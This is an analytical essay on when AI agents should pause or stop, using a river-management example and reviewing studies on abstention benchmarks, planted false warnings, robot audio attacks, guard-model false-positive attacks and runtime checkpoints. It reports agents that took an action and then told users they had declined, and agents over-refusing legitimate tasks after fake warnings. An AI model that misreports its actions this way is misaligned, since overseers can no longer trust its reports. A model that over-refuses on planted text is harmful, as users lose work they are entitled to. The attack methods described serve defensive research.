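Opus 4.7 was the only model that did better at stopping than at acting. On average, the agents failed about one in five tasks that they should have completed. Some of these failures were false alarms, and in others the agent didn't manage all the steps.

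The agents did best when they lacked a tool that the job required, passing 67% of those pairs, and worst when two sources of information contradicted each other, passing 28%. The low score on contradictions is discouraging for ontology shifts, because a shift may first appear as a contradiction, such as a survey that disagrees with the river authority's stock records. The agents were also no more careful when more was at stake. They stopped correctly in 58.5% of the tasks that involved changing something and in 61.8% of those that only called for a report.

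In 115 runs, or 2.6% of the tasks where it should have stopped, the agent took the action and then told the user that it had declined. The rate was higher for GPT-5.1, at about one in ten of the tasks that involved changing something. Seven models cancelled a flight before pointing out that the instructions for rebooking it were contradictory. A river agent that made the same mistake would open the barriers and then report that it was waiting for a ruling on what "native trout" means, so anyone who read only its reports would think the hold was working.

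In 74% of the failures on tasks where the problem became apparent partway through, the agent had already seen the evidence and went ahead anyway.

The newest models in the test were GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, so the scores may understate what agents can do now. But newer models were not always better at stopping. Across the generations that Liu and colleagues compared, Claude models gained 13 percentage points on the tasks where they should stop, and Gemini models gained 22. GPT-5 and DeepSeek models got better at acting but worse at stopping. Each model attempted each task only once, so its overall score has a margin of error of about 5.5 points either way.

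### False warnings in ordinary documents

*When Safety Becomes an Attack Surface* (Xiao, 2026) takes some of the tasks from *AgentAbstain*, which had no adversary, and adds one. The adversary plants a fake compliance warning in text the agent will read, such as the body of a document or a notes field. The official records, including the document's approval status, are unchanged, so the agent should still do the task, after checking the warning if necessary.

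Xiao started with 63 pairs in which the agent has to notice conflicting evidence or a new risk while it works. The planted text reached the agent in 51 of them. In the other 12, the software discarded the text. A retail system, for example, discarded it because the order forms had no place for free text.

Three models attempted the tasks with their ordinary instructions and again with an added instruction to put caution first. Xiao's main measure was induced over-abstention, the share of pairs in which the agent completed the clean task but failed the same task when it contained a false warning.

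| Model | Over-abstention, ordinary | Over-abstention, caution first | Clean tasks completed, ordinary | Clean tasks completed, caution first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 9.8% | 86.3% | 96% | 96% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 21.6% | 64.7% | 98% | 90% |
| GPT-5.4 | 27.5% | 41.2% | 88% | 71% |

The instruction turned Gemini 3 Flash from the hardest model to stop into the easiest. It still completed 96% of the clean tasks, so a developer who tested the instruction only on clean tasks would have seen no downside. The result for GPT-5.4 is harder to interpret, because the instruction also made the model fail more clean tasks.

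Part of the effect comes from the instruction's wording. It required the agent to stop and ask the user if it found any sign of a warning, hold or restriction, and it set no condition on where the warning came from. In one run, a DeepSeek agent noted that the file's own record listed it as approved and unrestricted, but still treated the planted warning as authoritative. The agent was following a badly written rule, and the rule for entering a hold could easily have the same flaw if it required the agent to stop whenever anything suggests that its goal has lost its meaning.

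A smaller test suggests that wording matters too. Xiao described the same real legal restriction in two ways, once as an emphatic warning and once as a list of facts about a court case. The agent should have stopped in both cases. DeepSeek V4 Pro stopped for all seven of the emphatic warnings and none of the factual descriptions. GPT-5.4 stopped for 95% of the warnings and 48% of the descriptions, and Gemini 3 Flash for 43% and 14%. Only the DeepSeek difference was statistically significant, and the pattern did not hold consistently when Xiao repeated the test on publishing tasks. If the effect is real, a fake alarm could stop an agent more easily than a true report written as dryly as a genetic survey usually is.

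### Robots that hear a warning

A robot that listens to people nearby has to respond when someone shouts that it is about to hurt them. In *Semantic Denial of Service in LLM-Controlled Robots*, Steinberg and Gal (2026) studied how an attacker could exploit this. They simulated a household robot run by a language model. At each step, the model received a picture of the room, its current task and a transcript of what the microphone picked up, then chose one of 25 actions. The attacker could only add short phrases to the transcript, like those people use in emergencies.

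Steinberg and Gal tested four models with seven sets of instructions. When the instructions treated the audio as trustworthy, the five most effective phrases stopped the robot in 45% to 84% of trials, depending on the model.

Two different warnings stopped the robot more often than the same warning twice (96.7% versus 69.4% for GPT-5-Nano). Steinberg and Gal think the models treat different warnings as independent evidence of the same emergency. This would be good reasoning if the warnings came from separate sources, but here they all came from one attacker. A river agent could make the same mistake if an irrigation company paid three consultants for reports that questioned the trout genetics.

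The defences often changed the form of the disruption without ending it. One defence, an instruction to treat all audio as unreliable, cut the share of trials in which Qwen3-VL stopped from 84% to 10%. But in 88% of trials the robot now spent its turn acknowledging the warning, so some kind of disruption still occurred in 98% of trials with the attack. Because the same instruction often made Qwen stall when there was no attack, the attack itself added only about 31.5 percentage points to the disruption rate.

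The same instruction worked much better on Gemini 3 Flash, where it cut disruption from 77% to 5%. However, with this instruction all four models responded to fewer than 7% of genuine hazards, so the robot was hard to disrupt mainly because it rarely responded to apparent hazards, including real ones.

Some attacks made the robot call a person for no reason. Steinberg and Gal point out that people who receive many false alerts learn to ignore them, which weakens the human backup as well.

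Steinberg and Gal tested whether safety training causes the problem by teaching models to take warnings seriously. They used a version of Qwen3-VL from which that training had been largely removed. It stopped in 14.5% of trials across all conditions, compared with 13.8% for the normal version. At least in this model, the weakness seems to come from a general tendency to follow instructions rather than from safety training.

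These experiments used a simulated robot, and every defence was a written instruction. Steinberg and Gal expect changes to the system around the model to work better, such as verifying a speaker's voice before the words reach the model, or giving the robot an emergency stop that doesn't depend on the model.

### Earlier attacks on cautious software

Software without a language model can also have this weakness. Wan, Shen and colleagues (2022), in *Too Afraid to Drive*, looked for it in Apollo and Autoware, two open-source systems for driverless cars. They built a tool, PlanFuzz, to test the part of the software that decides when to stop, turn or change lanes. PlanFuzz placed ordinary objects such as cardboard boxes and parked bicycles where they should not affect a sensible driver, and searched for cases in which the car changed its plan anyway.

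It found nine flaws. Eight could keep the car from reaching its destination, seven of them by making it stop permanently, and the ninth could cause an emergency stop.

One of the flaws in Apollo shows how reasonable precautions can add up. The software kept a margin of 0.4 metres from every obstacle and treated a lane as blocked if the remaining gap was narrower than the car, which was 2.11 metres wide. It applied the margin to objects beside the road as well. Take a lane 2.8 metres wide with a box 5 centimetres outside each edge. Each margin reaches 35 centimetres into the lane, so the software calculates a gap of

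2.8 − 2 × 0.35 = 2.1 metres,

and the car waits in front of an empty road.

Wan and colleagues suggest that a rival company might have a motive to cause such stops, although they do not report that any has done so. They also describe a Waymo car stuck beside traffic cones that were not blocking its way. It asked remote staff for help twice, which made matters worse, and the trip ended more than ten minutes late.

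Another kind of safeguard checks requests to a language model. Llama Guard, for example, is a separate model that labels conversations safe or unsafe. In *LLM Safeguard Is a Double-Edged Sword*, Zhang, Xiong and Mao (2025) found strings of about 30 characters that made Llama Guard 3 block more than 97% of harmless requests. The attacker needed to see the model's inner workings and tamper with the template that the user's software adds to each request. Without access to the inner workings, the attack blocked less than 16% of requests to GPT-4o.

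Llama Guard 3 was more vulnerable to deliberately triggered false alarms than the first version of Llama Guard. Zhang and colleagues take this as a sign that developers have paid too little attention to false alarms. A safeguard can get better at catching dangerous requests while becoming easier to trigger on purpose.

### Why no stopping threshold solves this

Making the agent harder to stop protects against accidental false alarms, but an adversary can cancel out the benefit.

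Suppose 1% of an agent's decisions are dangerous and it raises an alarm for 90% of those. Let f be the share of safe decisions that also raise an alarm. By Bayes' rule, the chance that an alarm signals real danger is

P = (0.01 × 0.9) / (0.01 × 0.9 + 0.99 × f).

The table shows what happens over 10,000 decisions if an adversary raises f from 0.1% to 50%.

| | f = 0.1% | f = 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Alarms for real dangers | 90 | 90 |
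| Alarms for safe decisions | 10 | 4,950 |
| Chance that an alarm is real | 90% | 2% |

The agent detects danger as well as it did before, but its alarms have become almost worthless as evidence.

Whether it should still stop depends on the stakes. Let H be the harm that the agent prevents by stopping for a real danger, and C the cost of stopping for nothing. Stopping is worthwhile when P × H > (1 − P) × C, which means that

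H / C > (1 − P) / P.

Without the adversary, the right-hand side is about 0.11, so the agent should stop even if a real danger is less serious than a needless stop. The adversary raises it to 55. If H is 20 times C, the agent now does best to ignore every alarm, including the 90 real ones, which helps an adversary who wants it to overlook a real danger. If H is 1,000 times C, the agent should stop for every alarm and give up half of its safe work, which helps an adversary who wants to paralyse it.

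The designer could demand stronger warnings before the agent stops. Ordinary noise produces few strong warnings, so a higher threshold removes more false alarms than real ones. But an adversary can copy the strong warnings. Suppose a share d of real warnings pass the threshold, and the adversary attaches a perfect copy of a real warning to a share a of the safe decisions. The copies pass as often as the originals do. Leaving out ordinary noise, the chance that an alarm is real becomes

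P = (0.01 × d) / (0.01 × d + 0.99 × a × d) = 0.01 / (0.01 + 0.99 × a).

Changing the threshold does not change P, because the threshold affects only d, which cancels out. If the adversary attaches copies to 56% of safe decisions, P is about 2% at every threshold. A higher threshold reduces needless stops, but it reduces the detection of real dangers in the same proportion.

In practice, false warnings are not perfect copies of genuine ones, so a better filter can still help. In the robot experiment, false warnings about a spill on the floor rarely worked, perhaps because the model could compare them with the picture. A false warning about a fault inside the motor worked more often, since no camera could check it. However, a filter can also make a safeguard less accurate. Zhang and colleagues tried two defences on Llama Guard. Both made the attack less effective, but the safeguard then caught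 fewer than 30% of unsafe requests and blocked more than 10% of safe ones when there was no attack.

The agent may also not know f. Suppose an adversary targets one river out of forty and raises the false alarm rate there to 50%, while the rate on the others stays at 0.1%. The average rate is then about 1.3%, at which an alarm has a 40% chance of being real. An agent using this average would trust alarms far too much on the river under attack and too little on the other thirty-nine. It would do better to keep a separate record for each river and each source of warnings.

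### Checking a warning before stopping

An adversary who can copy the text of a warning may not be able to alter the facts behind it. The main defence is therefore to look for those facts somewhere the adversary cannot write. Xiao tested a version of this called Verify-Before-Abstain, which works as follows:

1. Each record carries a label that shows how far the agent should trust its source.
2. If a warning comes only from an untrusted source, the agent looks for confirmation in official records, with a verification tool or in the content itself.
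3. If it finds confirmation, it stops and reports the problem. It also stops if the content is harmful in itself, for example because a document really does contain private medical data.
4. If it finds none, it carries on with the task and may mention the warning.

In the earlier example of 10,000 decisions, there were 90 real alarms and 4,950 false ones. If such a check confirmed 95% of the real alarms and 1% of the false ones, the agent would stop about 135 times, and 63% of those stops would be for real dangers. It would miss 14 or 15 of the 100 dangers, compared with 10 without the check. The improvement depends entirely on the check confirming real alarms more often than false ones, so it disappears if the adversary can make both pass equally often.

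Xiao tried the method on 15 pairs of document-analysis tasks and 16 pairs of publishing tasks. The table shows how often each agent completed a task that contained a false warning.

| Tasks and model | Ordinary | Caution first | Verify first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documents, DeepSeek V4 Pro | 80% | 27% | 100% |
| Documents, GPT-5.4 | 67% | 33% | 73% |
| Documents, Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 13% | 100% |
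| Publishing, DeepSeek V4 Pro | 69% | 19% | 75% |
| Publishing, GPT-5.4 | 50% | 31% | 38% |
| Publishing, Gemini 3 Flash | 81% | 38% | 75% |

Checking first beat putting caution first in all six comparisons, sometimes by a lot. Its gain over ordinary instructions was much smaller, and in the publishing tasks two of the three models did slightly worse with it than with ordinary instructions. A single pair is worth six or seven percentage points, so the smaller differences could easily be chance. So far, the evidence mainly shows that checking first undoes the harm caused by an indiscriminate instruction to be cautious.

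A defence that gets agents working again could also make them ignore real problems. Xiao tested this with seven cases per model, planting genuinely confidential information with a note about it from an untrusted source. The agent was supposed to avoid disclosing the information even though no trustworthy source had pointed it out. In the publishing tasks, the three models together leaked the information in 9 of 21 cases under ordinary instructions and in 6 of 21 with verification, though GPT-5.4 went from two leaks to three. In the document tasks, DeepSeek V4 Pro went from no leaks to one, and GPT-5.4 leaked nothing either way. There are too few cases to tell whether verification protects secrets better or worse than ordinary instructions, but it doesn't protect them reliably.

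The method also depends on official records that haven't been tampered with. In the document tasks, forging the trust label on a warning made little difference, because agents compared the warning with the official record. They stopped in 0%, 20% and 7% of the tasks, about as often as when the labels were accurate. When Xiao changed the official record as well, the agents stopped in 93% to 100% of the tasks. Xiao counts this as correct behaviour, since the changed record did forbid the action, but an adversary could stop the agents by making the same change. Xiao also supplied the trust labels in the experiment, whereas a real system would have to work out where each piece of text came from.

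Each check also takes effort. In the example above, the agent makes 5,040 checks to find 90 real alarms. If people do the checking, an adversary can flood them with requests, and the agents have to wait in a queue, as Waymo's cars did in San Francisco.

#### When the records use the old categories

An ontology shift creates another difficulty that Xiao's tasks do not include. The river authority's official database was designed before the genetic survey, so it has a field for "native" but none for lineage. If an outside laboratory reports that the native trout belong to three lineages, the agent will find nothing in the database to confirm it. Under step 4, it would dismiss the first true report of the shift and carry on as before.

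Missing confirmation is evidence against a warning only if the records would have contained what the warning claims had it been true. A database that lists every document under a legal restriction meets this condition, but a fish count that never recorded genes does not. With the fish count, the agent has to gather new evidence, for example by asking the laboratory whether it issued the report and then having a second laboratory analyse some of the same fish.

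Even a successful check would establish only that the report is genuine and that the lineages exist. The authority would still have to choose a translation, so the agent can use verification to judge whether it has good grounds to enter a hold, but verification does little to help it leave one.

### Keeping the question open

When an AI agent is already in a hold, an adversary who prefers the status quo can keep it there without faking an alarm, by stopping anyone from settling the question that triggered the hold. This argument rests on incentives, because nobody has documented such a campaign against an AI agent's hold.

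Suppose the agent keeps water in the reservoir until the panel decides what "native trout" means, and an irrigation company draws on that water. The company pays for a study that questions the genetic markers in the survey. It then asks for another season of samples, and later for a review of how the survey defined a hybrid. Each study is real, each request sounds reasonable, and a check of the source would find a properly signed report from a qualified laboratory.

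This can be very profitable. If the water is worth $3 million a year to the company and each study costs $300,000, a study pays for itself if it delays the ruling by just over five weeks. The studies don't have to persuade anyone that the survey was wrong, as long as the panel feels it should wait for the next study.

Small doubts can produce long delays. If the panel has a 50% chance of reaching a decision in any year, it takes two years on average, but if fresh objections reduce that chance to 10%, the average rises to ten years. By then the stopgap may be locked in, so the company may no longer need to pay for studies.

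The objections also make past waiting times a poor guide to when an answer will come, as a sudden queue of questions does. An agent that notices the delay may stop waiting and act on its best guess, which would defeat the company's plan but risk an irreversible mistake.

The closest experimental evidence comes from question-answering systems that look up documents before they reply. In *Beyond Explicit Refusals*, Zhang, Zhuang and colleagues (2026) planted one document for each question they targeted. The document was relevant enough for the system to retrieve and described made-up conflicts between sources or other reasons for doubt. An automated process rewrote it until the system gave a fluent reply that avoided committing to an answer.

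They tested three sets of questions, leaving out any that the system could not answer properly even when it was not under attack. On the three main models, between 80% and 98% of the replies became evasive. They also let the system read up to ten documents at a time, so that honest sources would outnumber the planted one. The attack remained about as effective, and became more effective against one model. Software for detecting refusals flagged almost none of the replies, because they resembled ordinary caution.

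The experiment mainly used Llama 2 and Mistral 7B, which are small, old models, and it tested question answering, where a system has no hold to maintain. Still, it shows that invented disagreement can stop a system from giving an answer it would otherwise have given. The irrigation company has an easier task because reasonable people already disagree about what "native trout" should mean.

The agent or the panel would be wrong to dismiss every objection from someone who stands to gain. The company's study might be right, and other parties have interests too. Anglers who want more fish would gain from a quick ruling for T2, and they could use the same suspicion to silence a biologist who had found a real error in the survey.

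A fairer test of each new objection is whether any plausible result would change the choice between T1, T2 and T3. A dispute over whether 30% or 35% of the trout are hybrids may not matter, but evidence that one of the lineages does not exist certainly would. The panel could also say in advance which results would settle the question, which would make it harder for the company to keep asking for one more study. A time limit would cap the company's gain from delay, although the company might then try to keep the question open until the limit ran out.

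The company's motive depends on what the agent does during the hold. If the agent released some of the water while it waited, the company would lose money every month and would want a quick ruling. But the anglers and anyone else who benefited from the release would have a reason to delay.

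## Limiting caution to the decisions in doubt

The river agent can keep releasing water while it waits for a ruling, because the doubt about "native trout" affects only some of its decisions.

### Holding only what the translations dispute

A narrow hold has four steps:

1. List the decisions that are due while the question is open.
2. Rank the options for each decision under every candidate translation.
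3. Hold the decisions whose ranking changes from one translation to another.
4. Carry on with the rest.

In the trout example, the water release goes ahead, while mixed breeding and barrier removal wait because the translations conflict on them. The agent also carries on with jobs unrelated to the dispute, such as replacing a broken thermometer.

This applies the unanimity rule to one decision at a time. If the agent had instead put all three actions into a single plan for the season, and their gains added up, the plan would score −9 under T1, +23 under T2 and +2 under T3. The negative score under T1 would block the whole plan, including the water.

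The agent can often divide a decision further. All three translations favour releasing water, but they disagree about where to send it. Suppose they would divide it like this:

| | Headwater stream | Second tributary | Third tributary |
|---|---|---|---|
| T1: each lineage | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| T2: whole population | 20% | 40% | 40% |
| T3: original lineage | 80% | 10% | 10% |
| Least that any of them would send | 20% | 10% | 10% |

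The agent can send 40% of the water immediately, in the amounts shown in the last row, and hold the other 60%. It can't hold it for long, because water left in the reservoir all summer helps no fish under any translation.

Dividing decisions works less well when they affect one another. A large release of water might raise the river above the barrier and carry fish over it, mixing the lineages while the decision about the barrier was still on hold. The agent therefore has to check how each agreed action would affect the disputed decisions, and in this case keep the river below the top of the barrier.

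### Small reversible steps

Designers could also let the agent take small steps on a disputed decision if it can undo them. For example, it might open the barrier for an hour to give the panel evidence about which fish use the gap.

Many small changes can add up to a large one. Suppose each opening leads 1% of the remaining pure fish to breed outside their lineage, and the rule allows any step that affects less than 2%. Every opening passes, but n openings reduce the pure share to 0.99^n of its starting value, which is about half after 69 openings. The limit should therefore apply to the total change since the hold began. With a total limit of 5%, the agent could open the barrier five times. The agent should count only changes it causes, or it may start to resist natural ones, as some of Krakovna and colleagues' agents did.

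The other weakness is that whether an action counts as "reversible" depends on the categories the agent uses. Suppose it moves 500 trout to a hatchery in July and returns 500 in October. In the old model, which only counts native trout, it has undone the move. But if the fish came from all three lineages and went back to whichever tributary was nearest, the agent has restored the number of trout but not the separate lineages. Opening the barrier also seems reversible because the agent can close it in minutes, but closing it can't separate fish that have already interbred.

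The agent can reduce this problem by checking, for each translation, whether undoing a step would restore what matters under that translation. It can also tag each fish with the place where it was caught, so that people can return the survivors to the right streams even if the category that matters turns out to be one nobody has thought of yet. Tags don't help with offspring born in the meantime.

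The agent can take an irreversible action if every translation supports it. For example, it can release the share of water that every translation supports, even though it can't put that water back in the reservoir.

### Degrees of stopping

When a narrow hold isn't enough, the agent can still do something less drastic than freeze.

| Degree | Robotaxi | River agent |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow hold | Drives on, but asks about the intersections it is unsure of | Does the agreed work and holds the disputed decisions |
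| Wind down | Finishes the trip and takes no new passengers | Finishes or reverses the current operation and starts nothing new |
| Park | Pulls over, out of traffic | Sets the gates to a low, steady flow chosen in advance |
| Halt | Stops in its lane | Leaves every gate and barrier exactly where it is |

Halting makes sense when an agent can no longer do anything else safely, as when a self-driving car can't detect what is around it. The river agent's gates and thermometers work as well after the genetic survey as they did before, so doubt about "native trout" is not a reason to stop adjusting the gates.

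The official definitions for cars do not make this distinction. *Minimal risk condition* (2023), from the British standards body BSI, defines the term as a "stable, stopped condition" that reduces the risk of a collision or other loss when a trip can't continue. The European definition in FAME's *Minimal risk condition (MRC)* (2023) is similar, and neither specifies where the car should stop. An international standard summarised in ASN's *Systèmes de transport intelligents* even treats stopping in the lane as one of the two simplest manoeuvres for reaching this condition.

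United Nations regulators now use the name "mitigated risk condition", a change that Smith had called unfortunate. Under the proposed guidance in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, the car should end up fully stopped with its parking brake on, but how it gets there can vary with the situation. SAE's *ADS* (2026), a comment from the engineering body that defined the levels of driving automation, points out that the UN text does not define an unsafe place to stop or require reports of cars that stop in one. A car stopped at the kerb and a car stopped in the middle of an intersection could therefore both meet the definition.

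The difference matters a great deal to other road users. *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) lists 42 incidents involving driverless cars on the night of the San Francisco blackout, compared with six on the previous Saturday. In seven of the 42, Waymo cars blocked public transport, delaying one transit vehicle by 41 minutes. The agency thinks it missed many other incidents because its staff were busy with the emergency.

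Waymo also used milder ways of stopping that night. After suspending rides, it told its cars to pull over and park, then brought them back to its depots in waves. But many cars had already halted by then, and the city received the most reports between 6 and 8 PM, after the suspension. Winding down takes time, so it works best if it starts before the queue for help gets long.

### Waymo's blackout flag

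Since the blackout, Waymo has also tried to have its cars need to stop and ask in fewer situations. It can now mark a region as blacked out, which tells the cars there why the signals are dark. At a hearing in March 2026, a Waymo director said that cars in a regional outage would not need to contact remote staff about dark signals, according to ABC7 News' *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (2026).

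In effect, somebody answers one question for the whole region. In the invented fleet described earlier, each car needed help after every 15 minutes of driving, and only 150 of the 800 cars could keep moving. If a flag removed 80% of the requests, each car could drive for 75 minutes before it needed help. The same operators could then keep 750 cars moving, and the other 50 would wait an average of five minutes.

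A flag could also remove checks that the cars still need. During the blackout, police directed traffic by hand at some intersections, where treating the dark signal as a four-way stop would be wrong. The flag should therefore indicate only whether the power is out, and the car should still be able to request a check on anything else that looks unusual.

There seems to be no public evidence of how the flag has worked in a later blackout, though Waymo's cars have since got stuck for other reasons. *July 4 Waymo gridlock in SF after dozens choke streets* (ABC7 News, 2026) reports that heavy traffic after a fireworks display on 4 July 2026 stranded dozens of them in San Francisco's Presidio, and that some ran out of power and had to be towed. Campbell (2026), in *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck*, reports that Waymo paused its service in the city in November after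 several cars failed to get through flooded streets and caused traffic jams. Both incidents show that fixing one known cause of stranded cars does little to prevent the next.

California has also started to apply caution to driverless cars by region. *Driverless cars can now get citations* (Rodriguez, 2026) reports that new state rules let local officials restrict the cars' access to certain areas during emergencies.

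### Partial help in place of refusal

Language models, similarly, can either stop completely or do part of a task. OpenAI used to train the models in ChatGPT either to answer a request in full or to refuse it, depending on what the user seemed to intend. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025) describes a newer training method based on whether the answer itself is safe.

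Two questions about igniting a fireworks material from a distance illustrate the problem. Answering either one fully requires the same details, but one sounds more suspicious. OpenAI's o3 model, which had the older training, refused the suspicious one and answered the other in full. GPT-5, which had the newer training, withheld the dangerous details even when the question sounded innocent. It referred the user to safety standards and offered to draw up a list of questions for the manufacturer.

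The newer method teaches a model to choose between a full answer, a general answer without the dangerous details, and a refusal that gives a reason and suggests alternatives. Training then rewards each response according to

r = h × s,

where h is how helpful the response is and s is how well it follows the safety policy, both from 0 to 1. Suppose a full answer has h = 1 and s = 0.2, a general answer has h = 0.6 and s = 1, and a bare refusal has h = 0.1 and s = 1. The rewards are 0.2, 0.6 and 0.1, so the model learns to give the general answer.

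Yuan and colleagues tested the method on about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT users and had another model grade the responses. GPT-5 responded safely more often than o3, by 9 percentage points on requests whose purpose could be harmless or harmful and by 10 points on malicious ones. Those two models differ in many ways besides their safety training, so the team also compared two versions of a smaller model that differed only in that training. The newer training made the smaller model safer on the ambiguous requests and about as safe on the rest, apart from a slight decline on malicious requests for help with wrongdoing.

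Human reviewers compared the same pairs of models on 2,000 prompts about illicit behaviour, without seeing OpenAI's policy.

| Comparison | Safe, older training | Safe, newer training | More helpful, older training | More helpful, newer training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller model, two versions | 87% | 90% | 30% | 53% |
| o3 and GPT-5 | 85% | 90% | 32% | 56% |

The newer models' mistakes also tended to be less serious. On 620 prompts related to biological risks, 14.7% of GPT-5's unsafe answers carried a moderate or high risk of harm, compared with 42.7% of o3's.

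The largest gain in helpfulness was for malicious requests, where the smaller model's safe responses improved by more than one point on a four-point scale. Part of this gain comes from the scale, which gives a bare refusal 1 point and a response that adds safety information 2. Still, an explained refusal is more useful than a bare one, and later work has pursued the more modest aim of making refusals more useful. *ALTSTEER* (2026) steers the model to add explanations and constructive alternatives without moving the boundary between answering and refusing.

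A river agent could give partial help in the same way. If an official asks how many native trout live below the weir, the agent can report the total and the estimated number in each lineage, then explain that the authority hasn't decided which of these to count. It can also draw up plans for the barrier under T1, T2 and T3 without carrying any of them out.

The training method would be harder to transfer. OpenAI had a written policy for each type of request, so the grader could score s. After an ontology shift, the same action can score 0 under T1 and 1 under T2. Designers could use the lowest score, but that would bring back the problems of worst-case planning.

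### What a hold should record

A narrow hold can spread if people forget its purpose. Staff may assume that all work on the trout has stopped, or a later version of the agent may treat the temporary hold as the goal. A short record of why the hold exists helps prevent both mistakes.

| Record | Entry for the river |
|---|---|
| What is unknown | Whether "native trout" means T1, T2 or T3 |
| What this blocks | Removing the barrier, breeding mixed stock, and sending out 60% of the water |
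| What continues | Releasing the other 40%, repairs, and sampling all three lineages |
| Who can settle it | The panel of biologists and officials |
| What would release it | A written ruling for this river that names one translation |

The record should also give a time limit and the action to take when it expires. The release condition has to be specific enough for an outsider to check, so "when the science is clearer" is too vague.

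Having the software that blocks an action write this record is safer than relying only on the agent's account. In the *AgentAbstain* tests, some agents took an action and then reported that they had declined it.

### A checkpoint outside the agent

Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian (2026), in *Designing for Doubt*, propose a system of this kind. They call it informed abstention, a pause that blocks the agent's next action, identifies what is missing and leads to a specific way of resolving it. Three kinds of gap can trigger the pause:

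- A specification gap, where the action lacks a necessary detail. If a user asks for a bonus for Sarah and the company has two Sarahs, the agent asks which one.
- A verification gap, where the agent can't confirm a fact it relies on, such as whether a server has restarted. It makes one limited check, then hands the problem to a person if it is still unsure.
- An authority gap, where nobody has approved an action with serious consequences. The agent states exactly what it is about to do and asks for approval.

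A runtime checkpoint, software between the agent and its tools, looks for these gaps before an action takes effect. It confirms that the required details are present, checks the state of the system up to five times, and uses a separate language model to judge whether the user has approved the action. That model receives the conversation but not the agent's reasoning, so flaws in the reasoning are less likely to mislead it. Without a record, a sensible pause can look the same as a crash. Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian recommend recording the time, the blocked tool, the missing condition, the user's message, what the agent did next and how it turned out.

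They tested the checkpoint in 144 simulated scenarios about staff records and computer servers. The agent was supposed to pause in 120 and go ahead in the other 24, where the user had given clear approval. They ran seven models through the scenarios with an instruction to work quickly, with written advice to be careful, and with the checkpoint. The results for four of the models are below, with the share of hazardous actions blocked before the slash and the share of approved tasks completed after it.

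| Model | Work quickly | Written advice | Checkpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 53.3% / 79.2% | 83.3% / 4.2% | 90.0% / 91.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 61.7% / 29.2% | 75.8% / 8.3% | 90.0% / 79.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 80.0% / 45.8% | 81.7% / 62.5% | 90.8% / 91.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 50.8% / 91.7% | 63.3% / 83.3% | 87.5% / 75.0% |

Written advice almost paralysed GPT-4o, which kept asking for approval it already had. The checkpoint blocked at least 87.5% of the hazardous actions for each of the seven models, and each model still completed at least 75% of the approved tasks. The paper attributes the remaining hazardous cases to agents that refused without calling a tool, so the checkpoint had no call to block and recorded nothing.

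The figures for approved tasks are less certain because they come from only 24 scenarios, so each scenario accounts for about four percentage points. Many of these scenarios are also paraphrases of one another. The team produced the full set of 144 scenarios by writing five variations of each of 24 originals, which suggests that the approved tasks come from only about four originals. The agents with the checkpoint were also told not to ask again once the user had approved an action. That instruction addresses the same mistake that the written advice caused, so it may explain much of the improvement.

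The checkpoint would probably miss an ontology shift. When the river agent calls a tool to move 200 native trout upstream, every required field is filled in, and the authority may have approved such moves before the survey. The only thing missing is an agreed meaning for "native". Designers could add a fourth check that compares the action's effects under each candidate translation and blocks the action if the translations disagree. But the software would need a list of translations and a way to predict effects under each one, which is much harder than checking for an empty field.

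### Drawing the boundary with failed concepts

A narrow hold requires the agent to know which decisions are in doubt. The main objection is that the agent has to judge this with a world model whose categories have just failed. It may sort its decisions into "releasing water" and "moving fish" when the distinction that matters divides each of those groups.

One reply is that the agent can see that T1 and T2 give different answers about the barrier without knowing what "native trout" means. It can then limit its caution to the decisions on which the translations differ. Many of its other concepts, such as water volume and temperature, also work as well as they did before.

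This reply is sound only if the right translation is among the candidates. Suppose a later study finds that some trout in the warmest tributary can survive heat that kills the rest, and the authority decides that it most wants to protect this trait. Years of cold water would have removed those fish's advantage and let the trait become rarer. T1, T2 and T3 all favoured the release, so the agent would have had no reason to hold it back.

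Errors of this kind tend to come together. Suppose there is a 90% chance that the right translation is on the list. If it isn't, each agreed decision has a 20% chance of doing harm. Over fifty decisions, the expected number of harmful ones is

50 × 0.1 × 0.2 = 1.

Although the agent makes about one mistake on average, it has a 90% chance of making none and a 10% chance of making about ten, perhaps before anyone realises that a translation is missing.

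A longer list makes this less likely, but it also means that more translations can block each action. Asking different people for candidates probably helps more than having the agent write variations on its own. Anglers, geneticists and people who live downstream may care about different things, whereas T1, T2 and T3 all came from the same survey.

Designers can also add a boundary that doesn't refer to trout. For example, the agent could hold any release that would take the river's flow or temperature outside the range of the past twenty years, even if every translation favours it. As de Blanc pointed out, sensor readings keep their meaning when the model changes. But this rule would delay the unusually large release that a severe drought may call for.

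The rule would also allow any harm that is already routine. If the authority has stocked the river with hatchery fish every spring for decades, the next stocking will look normal, even though the survey may show that stocking has been mixing the lineages.

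## Limiting how long caution lasts

Even with a narrow hold, 60% of the water stays in the reservoir and the barrier stays shut until the panel rules. If the panel never rules, the held water will never help any fish. The agent needs a rule for when to stop waiting and a plan for what to do next.

### When another month is worth it

The earlier calculation weighed a whole wait against acting at once, but an agent can also decide one month at a time. Let h be the chance that an answer arrives in the next month, c the cost of a month's delay, and G the gain from having the answer. If the agent would otherwise act on its best guess, G is the chance that the guess is wrong times the permanent loss from acting on it. The agent should wait another month only if

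hG > c.

For example, if the guess has a 40% chance of being wrong and a wrong guess would lose 30, G is 12. If each month of waiting loses 2, the agent should wait only while h is above one sixth.

The agent usually doesn't know h. Suppose it starts with a uniform prior, meaning that it treats every value of h between 0 and 1 as equally likely. If the true monthly chance is x, the probability of n silent months in a row is (1 − x)^n. Weighting each x by that probability and taking the average gives an estimate of

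h = 1/(n + 2).

| Silent months so far | Estimated h | Expected gain from another month | Cost of another month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/2 | 6 | 2 |
| 1 | 1/3 | 4 | 2 |
| 2 | 1/4 | 3 | 2 |
| 3 | 1/5 | 2.4 | 2 |
| 4 | 1/6 | 2 | 2 |

After four months without an answer, the agent stops waiting because the expected gain from waiting no longer exceeds the loss from delay. It had initially estimated an 80% chance of getting an answer in that time.

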